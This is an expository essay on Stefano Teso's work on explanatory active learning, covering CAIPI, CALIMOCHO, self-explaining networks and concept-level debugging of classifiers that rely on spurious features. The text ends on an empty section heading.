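# Stefano Teso on faithful explanatory active learning with self-explaining neural networks

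## How Teso's first method let people correct a model's explanations

Stefano Teso is a computer scientist at the University of Trento in Italy, formerly at KU Leuven in Belgium, who works on machine learning systems that people can understand and correct. In September 2019, he presented *Toward Faithful Explanatory Active Learning with Self-explainable Neural Nets* at a workshop in Würzburg. The paper argues that people can correct a neural network through its explanations only if those explanations reflect how the network reaches its predictions, and it proposes building the explanation into the network itself. This matters for human control of such systems because striking out a bad reason achieves little if the network never used it and the real reason stays in place.

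The paper revised a method that Teso had developed with Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt. They first described the method in a preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), and then in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a paper at a conference on AI and ethics.

### What labels alone cannot correct

Teso and Kersting started from active learning, a form of training in which the model chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label. Training begins with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. In each round, a selection rule picks an example that is expected to improve the model, often one for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The person labels it, and the model trains again. Labelling takes expert time, and a few well-chosen labels can improve the model as much as many random ones.

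Teso and Kersting objected that in active learning, a person labels examples without finding out what the model would have predicted, why, or whether her earlier labels changed anything. Showing her the predictions would not be enough to earn her trust, because the examples are selected because the model is uncertain about them, and its predictions are probably wrong. Teso and Kersting borrowed from psychology the idea that trust depends partly on "directability", the ability to take control quickly when something goes wrong, but in active learning she can control the model only through her labels.

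It gives weak control over a model that is right for the wrong reasons. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a clear example in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading the questioner's face.) One classifier did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses. But a heat map of the pixels behind its decisions was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of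 text printed on the image. When the researchers pasted such a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

The tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Test accuracy did not expose the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags. Active learning does not help either, since a person who correctly labels a tagged photograph "horse" gives the model one more example in which tag and label agree.

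### How LIME explains a single prediction

To show people the grounds of a prediction, Teso and Kersting needed a local explanation, an account of one prediction that usually takes the form of a weight for each input feature. They used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME is a post-hoc explainer, a separate procedure that explains a model already trained. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it. For a photograph it works like this:

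1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. (For a document, the pieces are words.)
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that lightly altered copies count for more.
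5. Fit a simple linear model, the surrogate, that predicts those probabilities from which patches are present. Allow it only a handful of non-zero weights.
6. Read off the surrogate's weights. A large positive weight means that the patch pushed the prediction towards the class, and a negative one that it pushed away.

In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the list of zeros and ones recording which patches that copy keeps, and $g$ the surrogate. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

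$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with it. Applied to the horse classifier, the procedure would find that the probability of "horse" drops whenever the corner patch goes grey and hardly moves when a patch of sky does, so the corner would get the large weight. The surrogate is still only an approximation and may misreport the model, an objection that Teso took up in 2019.

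Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence that such explanations help people spot a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group took a second look without the explanations, but the shift was large.

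In another of their experiments, crowd workers read LIME's explanations of a text classifier and marked words for deletion. After the researchers removed those words from the data and retrained the classifier, it did better on web pages from outside the original collection. Each deletion applied to every document, whereas Teso and Kersting wanted a correction tied to one prediction and made while the model was still learning.

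### The CAIPI algorithm

They called the general scheme explanatory interactive learning: the model explains its predictions to a person, who can correct both the label and the explanation. When the model also chooses the examples, as in active learning, the scheme becomes explanatory active learning. CAIPI is their algorithm for it. (Caipirinhas are made out of limes.) It starts from a labelled set, an unlabelled pool and a budget of rounds, and runs as follows:

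1. Train a model on the labelled set.
2. Choose an example $x$ from the pool with any active-learning selection rule.
3. Predict its label, $\hat{y}$.
4. Explain the prediction, here with LIME.
5. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
6. Receive the correct label $y$ and, where needed, an explanation correction $\mathcal{C}$.
7. Turn the correction into new training examples, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples.
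8. Add the labelled example and the counterexamples to the labelled set, and take $x$ out of the pool.
9. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

What the person has to do in step 6 depends on what she sees. If prediction and explanation are both right, she does nothing more. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, and CAIPI does not ask her to repair the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the components that the explanation lists as relevant and that she considers irrelevant. Those marked components are the correction:

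$$\mathcal{C}=\{\,j : |w_j|>0 \text{ and the person believes component } j \text{ to be irrelevant}\,\}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight that LIME gives to component $j$. In this form she can say that the model leaned on something it should have ignored, but not that it missed something it should have used.

Step 7 is the inventive part. For every marked component, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example, changes that component in each copy, and leaves everything else alone, including the label. Suppose a classifier scores photographs on two features, the outline of the animal and the source tag, each running from −1 (clearly absent) to 1 (clearly present), and answers "horse" when the score is positive. Training has left it with a weight of 0 on the outline and 1 on the tag. It meets a tagged photograph of a horse and gets it right. The person marks the tag as irrelevant, and CAIPI produces three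 copies with random tag values:

| Example | Outline | Tag | Label | Score from the tag alone | Score from the outline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1 | 1 | horse | 1 | 1 |
| Copy 1 | 1 | −1 | horse | −1 | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 1 | 0 | horse | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 3 | 1 | 0.5 | horse | 0.5 | 1 |

The two scoring rules give the same result on the original photograph. On the copies, the tag rule gets copy 1 wrong and cannot classify copy 2, while the outline rule fits all four rows. Retraining therefore pushes the classifier towards using the outline.

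Teso and Kersting explained why this works for linear classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. Each copy adds the requirement $y\langle w,\phi(\bar{x})\rangle \geq 1$, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $\phi(\bar{x})$ the copy's features and $y$ is 1 or −1. Only copies that lie exactly on the margin affect the solution, and for those the left-hand side equals 1. Subtracting the equation for one such copy from the equation for another gives $\langle w,\phi(\bar{x}_1)-\phi(\bar{x}_2)\rangle=0$. The copies differ only in the tag, so the weight on the tag must be zero. The derivation does not apply to a deep network, where the copies are only extra training data that make the shortcut less useful.

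The advantage of counterexamples is that they are ordinary data and work with any learner. Ross and colleagues had already corrected models by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the output was sensitive to features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant, but that requires a model with gradients, such as a neural network. With counterexamples, somebody has to decide how to alter a component without making the label false. Besides random values, Teso and Kersting allowed values copied from other training examples of the same class, but if every example of the class carries the same spurious mark, copying it changes nothing.

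Teso and Kersting also warned that early in training, the model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to the wrong parts of the example. They suggested withholding explanations until after a number of "burn-in" rounds.

### The experiments

For their image experiment, Teso and Kersting added a spurious feature to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a 4 × 4 patch of pixels in a random corner of every picture. The shade of the patch indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. They then trained a small neural network without corrections, with one, three or five counterexamples per training picture, and with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

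| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

A single counterexample per picture recovered most of the lost accuracy. The half-point lead over the gradient penalty is too small to rank the two methods. The experiment shows that counterexamples work when the corrections are perfect and plentiful. No person took part, and the network did not choose its own examples. The program randomised the patch in every training picture, as if an annotator had found it each time and marked it completely. The experiment did not test whether people reading LIME's output would find the patch, or how many corrections they would need to make.

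The text experiment did use active selection. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christian" and queried the annotator about the posts with the least certain predictions. With corrections, the words LIME picked out matched the truly relevant words better throughout training. A program again acted as the annotator, both here and in a further test on a toy dataset of coloured squares.

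Real people appeared only in the user study, and they corrected nothing. Seventeen undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course watched a machine supposedly learning to classify 3 × 3 black-and-white images. They knew the true rule: an image is positive if its two top corners are white. Each student saw three sessions of five rounds, with the same images and the same predictions every time, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Only the explanations varied. One session had none. In another, the two highlighted pixels settled on the top corners from the fourth round on. In the remaining session they never did. The students who answered "yes" afterwards numbered:

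| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 14 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 7 of 17 |

The clearest effect is that trust fell when the explanations were wrong, even though the predictions had not changed. The gains from good explanations are less certain, because some of them depend on two students.

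*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up whose authors include Teso and Kersting, reported consistent results from a larger study. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to one of three similar conditions and showed each of them 30 images while the machine's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Participants did not forgive wrong explanations even when the predictions were correct. In both studies, though, the researchers scripted the explanations. Highlighting the top corners was enough to suggest that the machine had learned the rule, and participants could not check whether those pixels had affected its predictions.

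## The 2019 argument for networks that explain themselves

Teso's 2019 paper keeps CAIPI's loop of prediction, explanation and correction but replaces the explainer. In CAIPI, the person corrects LIME's explanation of the model, and that explanation can be wrong. Teso instead uses self-explaining neural networks, which compute a prediction from the same weights they show as its explanation.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

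An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, whether or not that was sensible. The heat map that highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs was faithful, although nobody would accept a tag as a reason to see a horse. A map that highlighted the legs and mane would have been plausible, meaning that it matched what a person considers a good reason, but unfaithful, because the classifier was relying on the tag. Correctness is a property of the prediction, and "horse" was the right label regardless of the map. *Toward faithful and human-aligned self-explanation of deep models* likewise treats faithfulness and agreement with human knowledge as separate qualities.

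A faithful but implausible explanation is useful to someone who wants to repair a model because it exposes the fault. An explainer that made every map look sensible without changing the model would hide such faults.

### Why corrections need faithful explanations

The argument starts from the fact that a person can correct only what the explanation shows her. If LIME leaves out the source tag, she can't mark it, however much she knows about horses.

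The next premise is that LIME sometimes gets the model wrong. Two runs on the same photograph grey out different random patches, fit different surrogates and can produce different weights. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues, cites the 2019 paper for the point that this variance can give an imprecise picture of how a model decides. More altered copies would make the weights more stable, but the model has to run on every copy, and in an interactive system this happens at each query while the person waits. More copies also wouldn't help where the model's behaviour is too nonlinear for a linear surrogate. For example, if two patches matter only in combination, the best linear fit still gives each a separate weight.

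In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made the related criticism that most post-hoc explainers explain each input separately, so they can give contradictory explanations for two nearly identical inputs.

An unfaithful explanation can mislead the user in two ways. It may attribute a prediction to an irrelevant feature that the model ignores, so she corrects a fault that does not exist. Teso and colleagues call such requests deceptive for the user and uninformative for the machine. Or it may attribute the prediction to a sensible reason that the model did not use, so she leaves the real fault uncorrected and probably trusts the model more than before. The second error seems to me more dangerous for human control, because nothing in the interaction prompts anyone to look again.

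A constructed example shows the second error. Take the earlier two-feature horse classifier, with outline and tag again running from −1 to 1, and give it new weights:

| Feature | Weight the model uses | Weight the surrogate reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Source tag | 1.5 | 0.1 |

A tagged photograph of a horse scores 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, which is correct. The surrogate attributes almost all of this to the outline, so the person approves and moves on. An untagged horse then scores 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, and the classifier misses it. Had she seen the weights 0.2 and 1.5, she would have marked the tag at once. (LIME would hardly go this wrong on a model with two fixed weights. The invented numbers stand for a misreport of a far more complicated one.)

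### A network that shows the weights it uses

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, both at MIT, built their self-explaining network by making a linear model more flexible in stages. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can interpret it because the inputs mean something, each weight gives the direction and size of an input's contribution, and the contributions add. But it is too rigid for most problems that call for a neural network.

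They therefore let the weights depend on the input, with a neural network computing a fresh set for each one. They also allowed the weights to apply to concepts, such as a texture or a shape, instead of raw pixels. The prediction becomes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this particular input. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. Setting $h(x)=x$ gives an explanation in terms of the raw inputs. A classifier with several classes has one set of weights for each class.

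This removes the surrogate and its random samples. A single pass through the network produces both the prediction and the explanation, and a second pass produces the same ones. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, including Teso, call such explanations faithful in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2022) because the score depends only on the weights and the concept values. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) also calls for explanations tied directly to predictions, and proposes networks that are linear for each individual input.

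The formula alone guarantees little, however. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that with unconstrained weights the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. The weights could swing wildly between two almost identical photographs, and neither set would say much about how the model behaves. Their remedy is a stability penalty, added to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_x^h(x)\bigr\rVert .$$

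Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ measures how the output responds to small changes in each input, and $J_x^h(x)$ measures how the concepts respond to the same changes. If the weights were constant around $x$, the two terms would be equal and the penalty would be zero. Training thus pushes the network to behave, near each input, like the linear model its explanation describes. A coefficient sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for this behavior.

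### How CALIMOCHO learns from corrections

Teso named his algorithm CALIMOCHO, after a mixture of red wine and cola. It follows CAIPI's loop but uses a self-explaining network as the learner, so the person corrects the network's own weights. The algorithm adds a penalty to the training objective when those weights conflict with the person's corrections, instead of generating counterexamples. As Bontempelli and colleagues point out, this assumes that the concepts are fixed in advance and only their weights need correcting.

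With a squared penalty, the simplest choice, the objective for one corrected example is

$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}}\theta_j(x)^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the error on the label $y$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of features that the person marked as irrelevant, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The stability penalty can be added as a further term.

The horse example shows the effect. Treat the two weights as plain numbers $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let the label term ask for a score of 1.7 on the tagged photograph. With $\lambda=1$, the objective is $(w_1+w_2-1.7)^2+w_2^2$. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the objective, gives the following with a step size of 0.1:

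| Step | Outline weight | Tag weight | Score, tagged horse | Score, untagged horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.70 | −1.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 1.28 | −0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1.67 | 0.02 | 1.69 | 1.65 |

At first only the tag weight moves, since the label term is already satisfied. Once the score drops below 1.7, the label term pushes both weights up while the penalty keeps pulling the tag weight down, so the score ends up depending on the outline. Before the correction, every pair of weights that added up to 1.7 fitted the label equally well, and the penalty favours the pairs with a smaller tag weight. In a real network the weights are outputs, so training changes the parameters that produce them, and the correction can carry over to similar photographs.

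Teso's own penalty was apparently subtler than a squared one. Teso and colleagues describe it as a ranking loss, which depends on the order of the weights, designed for partial and possibly imperfect corrections. A simple ranking loss would penalize the network by $\max(0,|\theta_j|-|\theta_i|)$ whenever an irrelevant feature $j$ outweighed a relevant feature $i$. This suits a person who can say which of two features matters more but not what weight either should have.

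The squared form descends from the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Applied to the score $f$, that penalty adds up the squared sensitivities to the marked features, $\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}}(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2$. In a self-explaining network whose concepts are the raw inputs, each sensitivity has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\theta_j(x)+\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial \theta_i(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

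The first part is the weight that the person sees. The rest is the feature's indirect influence, through the weights that the network gives to the other features. The gradient penalty covers both, whereas CALIMOCHO's penalty on the visible weights covers only the first. The two penalties are nearly the same when the weights hardly change around $x$, which the stability penalty is meant to encourage. CALIMOCHO's advantage is that it penalises exactly the weights that the person judged.

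The two methods also get their annotations differently. Ross and colleagues designed their penalty for training on annotations collected beforehand, which, as Teso and colleagues note, most datasets lack. In an interactive method, the person needs to annotate only the faults the model displays.

### The colours experiments

Teso tested CALIMOCHO on a toy dataset that Ross and colleagues had designed so that labels alone could not settle what a model should learn. Each image is a grid of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, give its two rules:

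- The four corner pixels all have the same colour.
- The three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours.

Every positive image satisfies both rules and every negative image satisfies neither, so a model that has learned the wrong rule still classifies all the training images, and test images of the same kind, correctly. If the corner rule is the intended one, the top-row pixels have the same role as the source tag, and a user can detect the model's reliance on them only from its explanations.

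The corner rule also shows why the weights must depend on the input. Suppose a linear model had a fixed weight for each colour at each corner. An image with four red corners satisfies the rule, as does one with four blue corners. An image with two red and two blue corners breaks it, as does the same image with the colours swapped. Each pair of images contains every corner once in red and once in blue, so the scores of the two positive images have the same total as the scores of the two negative ones. No threshold can therefore separate the positives from the negatives. A self-explaining network avoids this problem by changing its weights from image to image.

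Teso, in *CALIMOCHO*, the public code repository for the paper, labels three experiments q1 to q3. The names of the result files record their settings in abbreviated form:

| Experiment | What varies | How training examples are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| q1, comparison with LIME | Apparently the number of repeated LIME runs | No queries |
| q2, amount of correction | The number of corrections, with a reference run without the penalty | By margin: the example whose two likeliest labels are closest |
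| q3, deeper network | The network's layers, with and without the penalty | At random |

The first experiment concerns the premise that LIME is unstable, and the second tests whether corrections help while the network chooses its own examples. The third tests whether the method still works in larger networks, but it selects examples at random, so it doesn't test active learning there. The repository's front page describes the experiments as preliminary and lists commands for running and plotting them, but gives no scores. Even good scores would be modest evidence, because the images have 25 pixels, the relevant ones are known in advance, and a script runs everything without a person. The case for CALIMOCHO in 2019 therefore rests mainly on the argument.

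### Can the displayed weights mislead too?

One objection is that the network producing the weights is itself opaque, so the person can see that the outline received a weight of 1 but not why. This matters because the formula does not ensure that the weights reflect everything that influenced the prediction.

If the horse classifier's score always equals the tag value, $f(x)=x_2$, a faithful explanation would give the outline a weight of 0 and the tag a weight of 1. But the network could also compute an outline weight of $x_2/x_1$ and a tag weight of 0, which gives the same score whenever the outline value $x_1$ is not zero. For a tagged horse, the explanation would then be "outline 1, tag 0". This looks perfect, and the arithmetic is exact, yet changing the tag from 1 to −1 flips the prediction because the outline's weight depends on the tag.

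This loophole is especially awkward for CALIMOCHO. If the person marks the tag as irrelevant, the network can satisfy CALIMOCHO's penalty by setting the tag's displayed weight to zero while its output still depends on the tag. Both the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and the stability penalty would discourage this. For the tagged horse, the output's gradient is (0, 1) and the displayed weights are (1, 0), so the stability penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas it would be zero if the weights matched the gradient. The claim to faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the stability penalty, which training trades off against accuracy rather than strictly enforcing.

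Teso, writing with Behrens and colleagues, later criticised that penalty. They object that self-explaining networks assume explanations vary smoothly, which is wrong near the decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the label. In one version of their colours experiment, a relevant pixel counts as +1 if it supports the label and −1 if it conflicts with it. Changing one pixel can flip the label and therefore the signs, but training a network to keep its weights steady tends to prevent the signs from flipping. They replaced the network with Gaussian processes, statistical models that let the designer choose how explanations carry over from one input to another.

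Building the explanation into the network removes the variation between runs and the computation needed for sampling. A trained network may still give a misleading explanation, and checking whether it does requires measurement.

A different objection is that the redesign may be unnecessary. Schramowski and colleagues corrected ordinary deep networks in a study of plant disease. Their general scheme requires only a learner and an explainer, each of which can be a black box. For the deep networks, they replaced LIME with GradCAM, which computes a heat map from the network's internal gradients, so it needs no random samples. They then penalised relevance that fell on regions marked as irrelevant. According to Teso and colleagues, this stopped the networks from relying on spurious features in hyperspectral images of plants, which record many more bands of light than a colour photograph. The method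 also trained faster than CAIPI and didn't need to store counterexamples.

That result weakens part of the 2019 case. Sampling variance and the computation needed for repeated queries are problems of LIME and similar methods, and a gradient-based explainer avoids both. The result also shows that corrections made through a post-hoc explanation can have their intended effect. The worry about misreporting remains, because a heat map summarizes a network that computes its prediction in some other way. According to the survey, some gradient-based explainers ignore information in a network's top layers. A heat map that no longer highlights the spurious feature is therefore weaker evidence of a successful correction than good performance on images without that feature.

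The choice also depends on whether a network already exists. A self-explaining network has to be designed and trained as one, whereas Schramowski and colleagues' approach can start from an existing network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola grant that post-hoc explanations may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

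## From correcting input features to correcting concepts

Teso's later work kept the central idea of the 2019 paper, that people should correct the explanations a model actually uses to make its predictions, but changed two other parts of the design. In CALIMOCHO, the network selects which examples the person sees, and the person corrects weights on features fixed in advance. From 2020 on, Teso and his co-authors questioned both choices.

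### When the model chooses what people see

If a model is corrected only on examples it is uncertain about, regions where it is confidently wrong are overlooked. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) described how this can mislead the person watching. She sees predictions and explanations only for the chosen examples, and after some training these can all be right while the model fails elsewhere. They called the resulting gap between apparent and real performance "narrative bias". Faithful explanations do not close this gap, because each can be accurate about its own example without revealing the model's errors on others.

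They illustrated the problem with 941 blue points scattered over a square and 100 red points in 25 small clusters. The classifier started with five labelled points, so it had examples from only a few red clusters. It was most uncertain around the edges of those clusters and kept querying points there. After 140 queries, it had still missed many of the other clusters.

Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, lets the person choose the examples. The system helps her find mistakes by showing a global explanation, which summarises the model's behaviour across all inputs. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) used a list of rules, usually 5 to 30, taken from a decision tree that imitates the classifier. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with an alkaline phosphate level above 73. A doctor who finds such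 a rule wrong supplies a patient who contradicts it, and the classifier retrains with that case included.

The comparison of methods on the coloured points uses two measures, F1 and narrative bias. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly assigns points to that class. Narrative bias is F1 on the queries minus F1 on the test set, so a positive value means the queries make the model look better than it is.

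| Who chooses the examples | F1 on test set | Narrative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model, by uncertainty | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Model, by uncertainty and typicality | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Person, without explanations | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Person, with global explanations | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The gain in F1 is the informative result. The bias of −0.69 is close to an artefact, because the person deliberately supplies examples that the model gets wrong. F1 on the queries is therefore near zero, and the bias is roughly the negative of the test score. The experiment also used a program in place of a person.

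Active learning does not always produce narrative bias. Choosing examples by uncertainty produced a positive bias in only three of 15 public datasets, but in all 15 after the researchers planted clusters of flipped labels in them. The danger depends on whether the model is confidently wrong on some kinds of input, which is hard to know beforehand.

Global explanations also bring back the problem that Teso tried to remove in 2019, because the rules are a surrogate for the classifier. Popordanoska and colleagues worked out how much this can cost. Let $h$ be the classifier, $h^*$ the correct one, $g$ and $g^*$ their summaries, and $L$ the error of one relative to another. Then

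$$L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*).$$

The person compares summaries, so at best she can reduce the middle term to zero. If a summary can differ from its classifier by up to $\rho$, an error of up to $2\rho$ may remain that she cannot see. They therefore recommended supplementing local explanations with global ones, shown periodically or on request, partly because global explanations take more effort to read.

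### Why pixel weights are hard to correct

The other change concerned the vocabulary of the explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive", and a heat map highlights the car. As Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, the map does not show whether the classifier responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty. Even if the map is entirely faithful, a person cannot use it to predict how the classifier will label a red tractor.

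Her corrections have the same limitation. If she marks the pixels of a source tag as irrelevant in one horse photograph, that mask does not fit the next photograph, where the tag may be in another corner. She would like to tell the model to ignore source tags altogether.

A concept-based model makes this possible by working in two stages, as the self-explaining network does when it learns concepts instead of using raw inputs. The first stage detects concepts, and the second combines them into a score for each class, usually as a weighted sum. But the detectors are normally opaque neural networks, so an explanation can now go wrong at either stage.

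### Faults in the concepts and faults in the weights

Bontempelli and colleagues built their debugging framework on this division. They first ask whether the model has enough good concepts to reach the correct label for a given example. If it does, the person corrects the weights; otherwise she has to correct the concepts, because no set of weights can make up for inadequate ones.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Correction |
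|---|---|---|
| Weights | A source tag counts towards "horse" | Mark the concept as irrelevant |
| Concept detection | The model fails to recognise wings | Label images for the presence of wings |
| Reasons behind a concept | A "yellow square" concept responds to anything yellow | Correct the explanation of the concept itself |
| Meaning of a concept | A concept responds to seemingly random patches | Tell the model to avoid it |

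CALIMOCHO's penalty on the weights does not carry over to learned concepts. An instruction to ignore concept 3 becomes misleading as soon as training changes what concept 3 detects. The model can also relearn the forbidden concept in another position.

Bontempelli and colleagues give an example in which half the positive images contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle. By accident, every positive training image also contains a yellow square. A model with two concepts can classify the training images perfectly from the square alone. If the person forbids concept 1, which detects the square, the model can detect it with concept 2 instead.

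Their proposed loss therefore keeps a memory $M$ of rejected concepts and penalises any current concept that resembles one of them:

$$\sum_{c\in M}\sum_{j} w_j(x)^2\,\kappa(c,c_j),$$

where $w_j(x)$ is the weight of current concept $c_j$ and $\kappa$ measures similarity from 0 to 1. If concept 2 now detects the square and has a weight of 1, a penalty attached to concept 1 may be zero, whereas this one is $1^2\times 1=1$.

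The simplest version of the similarity measure $\kappa$ checks how often two concepts respond to the same images, which would make "wheel" and "licence plate" nearly identical. It would also link the yellow square to the green circle, since they appear together in half the positive images, and so penalise a concept the model ought to use. Comparing where in each image the concepts respond avoids this.

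The paper contains no experiments. It also leaves part of the 2019 problem unsolved, because explaining why an opaque concept detector responded still requires a post-hoc explainer. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest building any detector that the person needs to correct from simpler concepts, such as colour and shape.

### Telling a network what to forget

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, by Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), then presented a working system. Part-prototype networks classify an image by comparing its patches with learned parts, such as a particular kind of wing or beak. During training, the network periodically replaces each learned part with the closest patch from a real training image, so it can always show the person an example of each part. The weights do not vary with the input, so a tag's influence cannot be hidden in the weight of another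 feature, as it could be in a self-explaining network. The influence could still be hidden in how the network detects the parts.

The researchers' method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

1. For each learned part, show the person the training images that activate it most, with the matching region highlighted.
2. If the region is spurious, cut it out and add it to a list of things to forget, either for one class or for all of them.
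3. If the region is especially good, add it to a list of things to keep.
4. Retrain the network with a penalty for each list, and repeat until the person finds no more faults.

The two penalties are

$$\ell_{\text{forget}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f),\qquad \ell_{\text{keep}}=-\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\min_{p\in P_y,\,u\in V_y}\mathrm{act}(p,u).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ is the set of learned parts for class $y$, and $F_y$ and $V_y$ are the sets of cut-outs to forget and to keep. The activation $\mathrm{act}(p,f)$ is high when part $p$ closely matches cut-out $f$. The first penalty lowers the strongest match between any part and any cut-out to forget, so moving the spurious feature to another part brings no advantage.

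Deleting a bad part would be simpler, but the network could learn it again. Freezing the remaining parts prevents that, but they may be poor because the network had been relying on the shortcut. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* similarly argues that removing concepts is not enough if the remaining ones are incomplete or entangled. A related proposal, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, converts the person's feedback on concepts into labels for individual examples and retrains the model with them.

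Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species from CUB200, a standard collection of bird photographs. They added coloured squares to the training images of three species and left the test images clean. They mainly compared ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL, an earlier method that penalises parts for responding to pixels an annotator has marked as irrelevant. ProtoPDebug received three marked examples, one of each square, and matched a network trained without any squares. IAIA-BL did not improve with three pixel masks and still fell short with a mask for every training image. This supports the claim that a correction to a concept carries over to other images, at least for a spurious feature that always looks the same.

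The next test used natural backgrounds, and this time people supplied the corrections. In each round, ten new participants without special training judged whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. In the first round, the network was relying on branches and sky. After correction, it began relying on the sea instead, and a second round of corrections removed that shortcut too.

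Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Attribution precision, roughly the share of a part's response that falls on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. F1 rose by 0.26 for two of the five species and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the other three. The researchers had picked species with especially misleading backgrounds, so a typical bird classifier would probably gain less.

Bontempelli and colleagues also tried to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where earlier classifiers had relied on marks left by the imaging process. The training set had 7,390 negative images and only 250 positive ones, and the test images came from other collections. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the classifier was still a poor diagnostic tool. Members of the laboratory made the corrections, so the result does not show whether radiologists would find the faults.

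### Splitting a concept that mixes two things

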